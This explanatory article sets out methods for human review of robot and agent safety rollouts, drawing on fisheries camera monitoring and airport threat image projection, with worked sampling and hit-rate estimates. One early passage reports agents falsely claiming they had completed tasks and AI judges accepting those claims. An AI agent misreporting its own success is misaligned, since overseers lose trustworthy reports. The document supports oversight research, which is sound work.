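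One way to limit both problems is to show reviewers evidence instead of a verdict. "Possible contact between elbow and glass at 12.4 seconds" gives them something to check, while "unsafe, 93% confidence" mainly invites them to agree. Choghari and colleagues similarly sent uncertain clips to people along with the frames that had triggered the model. Evidence can still mislead, because a reviewer who goes straight to the suggested moment may ignore the rest of the run.

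Machine verdicts may also be least reliable on the cases where reviewers most want help. Sun and colleagues tested 27 AI models as judges of whether computer-use agents had completed their tasks. On a set of hard cases, drawn mostly from runs that human annotators had disagreed about, the best model was right less than 70% of the time and the average was 52%. The models mostly erred by accepting an agent's false claim of success. A model that was equally lenient about safety would push a divided panel towards "safe", so it shouldn't have the deciding vote.

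### An order of work

These results suggest the following order for rollouts that people review, but no agent study has tested it as a whole.

1. Two people watch the rollout independently. Each records a verdict, the time of anything suspicious and how confident they are, and the team locks these records.
2. The reviewers then see the machine's evidence, such as a spike in contact force or a frame to check. They can revise their verdicts, but the team keeps both versions.
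3. An adjudicator examines every rollout on which the reviewers still disagree or a specific report remains unexplained. The adjudicator sees the footage and the evidence without the reviewers' names.
4. Other reviewers check a random sample of cleared rollouts, including those that the machine cleared without human review and those that both people passed. They don't know which rollouts these are, because the team mixes them with ordinary work and some seeded violations.

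The sample in the last step has to be random. If the team checks only the cleared rollouts with the highest risk scores, it will never find the violations that the machine scored as low risk. The sample also has to be large. If the machine has cleared 5,000 rollouts that contain 17 violations, and people with a hit rate of 70% check 500 of them at random, there is a 29% chance that they will find no violations.

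## A full review plan and an estimate of what it missed

Suppose a team is testing a household robot with three safety constraints. The robot must not touch a person, must keep any knife it carries at least 10 centimeters from people, and must not leave an object unstable. The team has recorded all 20,000 of the robot's rollouts, each about two minutes long. The plan below is one way to review them. Its thresholds, times and sample sizes are examples, and nobody has tested the whole procedure on agents.

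### Sensors, rules and reviewers

| | Contact with a person | Knife clearance | Unstable objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Two cameras at right angles, and contact sensors on the arm and gripper | The same cameras, with software that tracks the knife and the person | The same cameras, which keep recording for ten seconds after the task ends |
| Violation | The moving robot, or anything it holds, touches a person's body or clothing | Less than 10 centimeters between the knife and the nearest part of a person | An object that the robot moved or bumped is still moving five seconds later, or ends up with more than a quarter of its base over an edge |
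| Exception | The person touches a robot that is standing still | None | A person moves the object in the meantime |
| "Cannot tell" | Something hides the nearest point from both cameras, and no sensor covers it | The measured gap is between 9 and 11 centimeters | Neither camera shows the object's base |
| Replays after the first viewing | Half speed around each possible contact | Half speed around the closest approach | Each release or bump, then the last ten seconds |
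| Reviewers | Two | Two | Two |
| Adjudicator's main evidence | Contact sensors, then video | Tracked distance, then video | Video |

The cameras record 60 frames per second, so they can capture any contact that is in clear view and lasts at least 17 milliseconds. The "cannot tell" range for knives assumes that the tracking software is accurate to within a centimeter.

The knife rule has no exception for handovers, because handing someone a knife is probably when the robot is most likely to cut them. The robot has to put the knife down and let the person pick it up. A team that wants its robot to hand over knives should write a separate rule.

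Each rollout follows the steps from the previous section in order, with the sensor readings as the machine's evidence. The two reviewers answer one question for each constraint, using the replays listed in the table, and don't judge whether the robot completed its task.

### The hours it takes

The team reviews 1,000 rollouts chosen at random and 300 that an automatic checker scored as risky. It also hides 60 seeded violations (clips with a known violation) among them. The table assumes that each reviewer spends four minutes on a rollout, including two on the first viewing.

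| Work | Amount | Time for each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 2,000 viewings | 4 minutes | 133 |
| Targeted sample | 600 viewings | 4 minutes | 40 |
| Seeded violations | 120 viewings | 4 minutes | 8 |
| Adjudication | 200 rollouts | 6 minutes | 20 |
| Making and checking the seeds | 60 clips | 20 minutes | 20 |
| Training | 5 people | 6 hours | 30 |
| Total | | | 251 |

Reviewing all 20,000 rollouts this way would take about 2,700 hours for the viewings alone. For fishing footage, Stahl and Carnes recommend no more than six hours of review a day, with breaks and other duties in between. At that pace, four reviewers would finish their combined 181 hours of viewing in about eight working days.

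### Random and targeted samples

The random sample shows how often the robot breaks a rule. The targeted sample finds more violations for the same effort, which helps developers fix them, but it can't show how common they are.

Suppose the checker gives 1,000 of the 20,000 rollouts a high risk score. One in ten of these contains a violation, compared with one in 500 of the other 19,000. That makes 100 + 38 = 138 violations, a true rate of 0.69%. If reviewers miss nothing, the two samples give the following results on average.

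| Sample | Rollouts | Violations found | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.69% |
| Targeted, from the high-risk group | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Both, simply added together | 1,300 | 36.9 | 2.8% |

Adding the samples together gives a rate four times too high, because high-risk rollouts make up about 27% of the combined sample but only 5% of all rollouts. The result also depends on how many high-risk rollouts the team chose to review. If the team reviewed 600 of them next month, the apparent rate would rise even if the robot hadn't changed.

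To use both samples, the team has to calculate a rate for each risk group and weight it by the group's share of all rollouts. About 50 of the random rollouts will have high risk scores, so the team has reviewed 350 rollouts in that group and found 35 violations, or 10%. It has reviewed 950 in the other group and found 1.9, or 0.2%. The weighted rate is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.2%, which is 0.69% again.

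The weighted estimate is also more precise than the random sample alone, with a standard error of about 0.15 percentage points compared with 0.26. This works only if the team draws its 300 targeted rollouts at random from the high-risk group. If it takes the 300 with the highest scores, they don't represent the group's other 700, and the team should treat those 300 as a third group.

Reviewers should not know which sample a rollout comes from. If they knew, they would probably look harder at rollouts labeled risky, and their hit rate would differ between the samples.

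### How fisheries review their footage

Fisheries agencies have run this kind of review for years. In electronic monitoring, cameras on a fishing vessel record the crew at work, and reviewers on shore count the catch and the discards, which are the fish the crew throws back.

In one program for New England groundfish vessels, NOAA Fisheries (2024) required cameras on every trip and aimed to review 35% of trips, or 50% for vessels new to the program. On the US West Coast, the base review rates in NOAA Fisheries' *Electronic Monitoring (EM) Reimbursement Program* (2026) are 100% of hauls for Pacific whiting and at least 10% for bottom trawls and nontrawl gear. Emery, Noreiga and colleagues (2026), in *The capability of electronic monitoring to measure logbook reporting performance*, describe an Australian tuna and billfish fishery that aims to review at least 10% of sets (a set is one deployment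 of a long fishing line). In 2021–2023, it reviewed 9.3% to 9.9% of hooks.

The New England program randomly chooses which trips to review only after the vessel has returned and submitted its report, so crews can't be more careful on the trips that reviewers will see. A robotics team can do the same by recording every rollout and choosing a random sample afterwards, so that nobody can prepare the robot or the kitchen for the reviewed runs.

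The 35% review rate comes from an analysis of earlier trips, where it was the lowest rate that kept the standard error of the discard estimates to an acceptable 30% of the estimate. Meeting the same target for rare violations requires finding about 11, because the relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number found. At a true rate of 0.69% and a hit rate of 70%, this would take about 2,300 random rollouts. The 1,000 in the plan would yield about five violations and a relative standard error of about 45%.

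A team that has fully reviewed an early batch can use it to test smaller sample sizes before choosing one. Smith (2019), in *Logbook Auditing for EM*, did this for West Coast fisheries by simulating a range of partial audits on footage from 2016–2018 that reviewers had watched in full.

NOAA Fisheries' *Sector Operations Plan, Contract, and Environmental Assessment Requirements* (2026) also has rules for footage that reviewers can't judge. If the video is missing or obstructed and the reviewer can't confidently follow what happened to the catch, the haul counts as unobserved. The agency then uses another source for that trip, such as the skipper's own report, corrected for how accurate that vessel's past reports were, rather than assuming that the crew discarded nothing.

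The agency makes the same correction for trips it didn't select for review. A robotics team could use an automatic checker in place of the skipper's report. If the checker flags 12 rollouts in the random sample and human reviewers find 8 violations in the same sample, the team can estimate the total number of violations by multiplying the number of flags across all 20,000 rollouts by 8/12. The team still needs to correct separately for violations the reviewers miss, and the ratio may no longer hold after the robot's policy changes.

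### What the comparisons with logbooks found

Emery and colleagues compared reviewers' counts with skippers' logbooks for 2,226 sets. Average counts of kept fish differed by 6% or less for all six main species, but average counts of discards often differed widely. Skippers reported about three discarded yellowfin tuna per set, while reviewers recorded about one.

The gap doesn't show which count was right. Some fish may never have come into view, and reviewers may have recorded others only as "tuna" when they couldn't identify the species. The two counts also weren't fully independent, because reviewers could recheck the footage when they had counted fewer fish than the skipper.

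Averages can hide errors in opposite directions. For discarded swordfish, the average difference was almost zero, yet in half of the sets one source recorded none while the other recorded at least one. A robotics team that compares its reviewers with a contact sensor should therefore match individual contacts as well as compare totals.

A few vessels also reported no discards even though reviewers had seen some, which didn't show in the fleet averages. For robots, the equivalent check would be to compare results separately for each task, kitchen and policy version.

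Reviewers also disagree with each other, mainly on discards. On the 30 hauls that all three of Stahl and Carnes' reviewers watched, their totals ranged from 72% to 92% of the discards that onboard observers had recorded. Retained fish stay in view while the crew handles them, but discarded animals may appear only briefly. People reviewing robot video will probably disagree about brief violations in the same way.

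NOAA Fisheries checks each new reviewer's work on their first three trips before certifying the reviewer, and later reviews a subset of trips itself. In the Australian fishery, a second analyst re-reviews about 10% of the sets, but the contractor keeps the results internal, so outsiders can't tell how often its analysts disagree.

Finding out what the camera missed requires an independent record, because a second reviewer can only check the same video. In Hawaii's deep-set longline fishery, observers went on 20% of trips when Stahl and Carnes did their study. NOAA Fisheries' *2026 Observer Coverage Rate for the Hawai‘i Deep-Set Longline Fishery* (2025) set the rate at 7% while the agency expands electronic monitoring. With observers on a smaller share of trips, there are fewer chances to find out what the video leaves out.

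### Seeded violations and airport screening

Airports have long used seeded cases. In threat image projection (TIP), software inserts a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-rays of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was a projected image. If it was, the screener examines the bag again with the image removed.

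The best evidence that TIP measures real detection comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). The study analyzed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

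An earlier study found a modest correlation in one data set and none in a second. The newer study is much larger, so TIP probably distinguishes better screeners from worse ones. But screeners caught only 79% of the items in the covert tests, less than their TIP hit rate. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who catches 90% of projected threats should not be expected to catch 90% of real ones.

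Measuring an individual reviewer takes many seeds. While the average hit rate was below 90%, about 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Later, when most screeners caught nearly everything, reaching 0.7 took up to 189 projections. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect individuals, which took 159 to 324 projections.

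In the robot plan, each of the four reviewers sees about 30 seeds. If robot seeds behaved like the airport's projections, 30 would give a reliability of only about 0.4. The team can use the seeds to estimate its overall hit rate, but not to rank its reviewers. Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005) likewise recommends combining data to get a large enough sample.

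### Whether seeding improves detection

There is less evidence that TIP makes screeners better at detecting threats. Supporters expect it to help because screeners see threats more often and get regular feedback. TIP hit rates rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, but their study had no comparison group without TIP. Screeners could have improved through experience or training, or the airport could have hired better ones. Screeners may also have learned to recognize the images, since the airport was required to replace only a small share of its library each year.

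Seeded clips may help reviewers detect unsafe behavior, since short bursts of common targets with feedback helped people find rare ones in experiments. But TIP raised the share of bags with a threat to only 2.9% at this airport, and viewers in the dashcam experiments still missed many hazards when 4% of clips contained one. The 60 seeds in the robot plan make up 4.4% of the clips, so the team should use them to measure detection and not rely on them to improve it.

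Seeding could also do harm. Buser and colleagues cite a concern that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system shows it contains no projected threat. Similarly, a reviewer who has just found a seed might pay less attention to the next few clips. The plan partly avoids this problem by revealing which clips were seeds only after the whole batch is finished.

### When seeds are easier than real violations

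Seeds often look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and found visible flaws or an implausible scenario in 34% of them, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through a shoe, or a gun on top of a small purse where nobody would try to hide it. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray and 8% of those with a bag or suitcase. Riz à Porta and colleagues expect such images to be easier to detect than real threats, which would make the hit rate too high.

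Staged robot violations could have similar flaws. An actor may hold a hand unnaturally still while the robot approaches, or every staged clip may come from the same kitchen. Reviewers could learn to recognize the actor without getting better at noticing contact. The team can reduce this risk by using the same people and kitchens for some safe clips, including near misses. A blunt replica knife would make staging safer, as long as it looks real on video.

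Real violations from earlier rollouts are the most realistic seeds. Stahl and Carnes did something similar by choosing fishing trips on which onboard observers had recorded protected animals, and not telling the reviewers. One reviewer missed a leatherback turtle, apparently after skipping footage in which the crew seemed to have stopped fishing. The crew had stopped to free the turtle. A Risso's dolphin was also missed, probably for the same reason. People reviewing robot video might likewise skip a pause that the robot made because it had bumped into someone.

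The hit rate in that study depends on which animals are counted. Reviewers found 41 of the 44 turtles, marine mammals and albatrosses visible in their footage (93%), counting each animal once per assigned reviewer. Including the protected sharks, which may not have been visible, and the albatrosses that never appeared on camera lowers the rate to 44 of 64 (69%). Seeds chosen because they are clearly visible can therefore be used to estimate only what reviewers miss, while cases from an independent record can also be used to estimate what the cameras miss.

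However, the team can't test a contact sensor with violations that the sensor found. For these seeds, it should count only the verdicts that reviewers locked before they saw the sensor readings. It should also stage some violations where the robot has no sensors.

The difficulty of the seeds should depend on their purpose. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%, because otherwise the scores can't separate good screeners from very good ones. But unusually hard seeds would make the team's hit rate on ordinary violations look too low. Seeds used to estimate what reviewers missed should be about as hard to spot as the violations the robot actually commits.

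### Estimating what the review missed

Suppose the team reviews a later version of the robot in the same way. Reviewers catch 42 of the 60 seeds, a hit rate of 70% (95% confidence interval about 57% to 80%). A seed counts as caught only if the final verdict, after adjudication, identifies the right event. The review finds no confirmed violations in the 1,000 random rollouts.

If a share p of rollouts contain a violation and the review catches a share H of these, each randomly chosen rollout has a chance of pH of producing a confirmed violation. The chance that n rollouts produce none is (1 − pH)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / H, or about 3 / (nH).

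| Assumed hit rate | Upper limit on the violation rate | Violations this would allow in 20,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30% | 60 |
| 80%, the top of the interval | 0.37% | 75 |
| 70%, the estimate | 0.43% | 85 |
| 57%, the bottom of the interval | 0.52% | 104 |

Ignoring the missed seeds would give 0.30%, which is correct only if reviewers miss nothing. The team should report 0.43% as its main result and 0.52% as the more cautious one.

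Strictly, 0.52% is no longer a 95% limit, because both the hit rate and the number of violations in the sample are uncertain. Allowing a 2.5% risk of error for each keeps the total risk to about 5% and raises the limit to 0.64%.

More seeds would help less than more random rollouts. Adding 180 seeds, with the same hit rate, would lower the cautious limit from 0.52% to 0.47%. Reviewing 180 more random rollouts instead would lower it to 0.44% and require no staging.

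The overall hit rate can also hide a weakness in one constraint. Suppose the 60 seeds include 20 for each constraint, and reviewers catch 18 contacts, 15 knife violations and 9 unstable objects. For unstable objects, the hit rate is 45% and the upper limit is 0.66%. With only 20 seeds, the interval for that hit rate runs from about 26% to 66%, and at the low end the upper limit rises to about 1.2%. The team should probably fix the review of unstable objects before it collects more footage.

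These limits assume that reviewers catch real violations as often as seeded ones. If they catch only half of the real ones, the limit is 0.60%. If they catch 70% of the visible ones but the cameras and sensors miss a quarter of all violations, the overall hit rate is 52.5% and the limit is 0.57%.

The calculation also treats the rollouts as independent. If all 1,000 came from the same few kitchens, they would provide less information about other homes than 1,000 independent rollouts would. A violation in the targeted sample would show that the rate is above zero, even if the random sample contained none.

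If the random sample contains violations, the team can divide the observed rate by the hit rate. Seven confirmed violations in 1,000 rollouts would be 0.7%, or 1.0% after correction, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 2.1%. Most of the uncertainty comes from having found only seven violations.

### Warning signs

The table lists patterns that suggest a problem with the review, along with their most likely causes. The team should check that a cause applies before changing anything.

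| Warning sign | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers agree on almost every rollout but catch few seeds | They overlook the same things, or the camera doesn't show them | Check whether the missed seeds are visible, then move the camera or practice on similar clips |
| Reviewers catch nearly all seeds but miss contacts that the sensors register | The seeds are too easy or look staged | Use real violations and less obvious cases as seeds |
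| The hit rate rises on old seeds but not on new ones | Reviewers recognize the old clips | Replace them, and estimate the hit rate from new seeds only |
| The reported violation rate and the hit rate on seeds fall together | Reviewers have become stricter about what they flag, or less attentive | Correct the rate for misses, and have reviewers score earlier clips again |
| One constraint gets many "cannot tell" verdicts | The recording doesn't show what the rule requires | Add a camera angle or sensor, and don't count these rollouts as safe |
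| One reviewer flags far more rollouts than the others | That reviewer interprets a rule differently or needs less evidence | Compare hits and false alarms on seeds and safe near misses, then clarify the rule |
| Reviewers flag seeds, but the final verdict is "safe" | The adjudicator demands too much evidence | Require specific evidence to dismiss a flag |
| The targeted sample contains no more violations than the random one | The risk score doesn't predict violations | Change the score, and rely on the random sample in the meantime |
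| The violation rate jumps when the team reviews more risky rollouts | Someone has pooled the samples without weights | Recalculate the rate for each risk group and weight it by the group's size |
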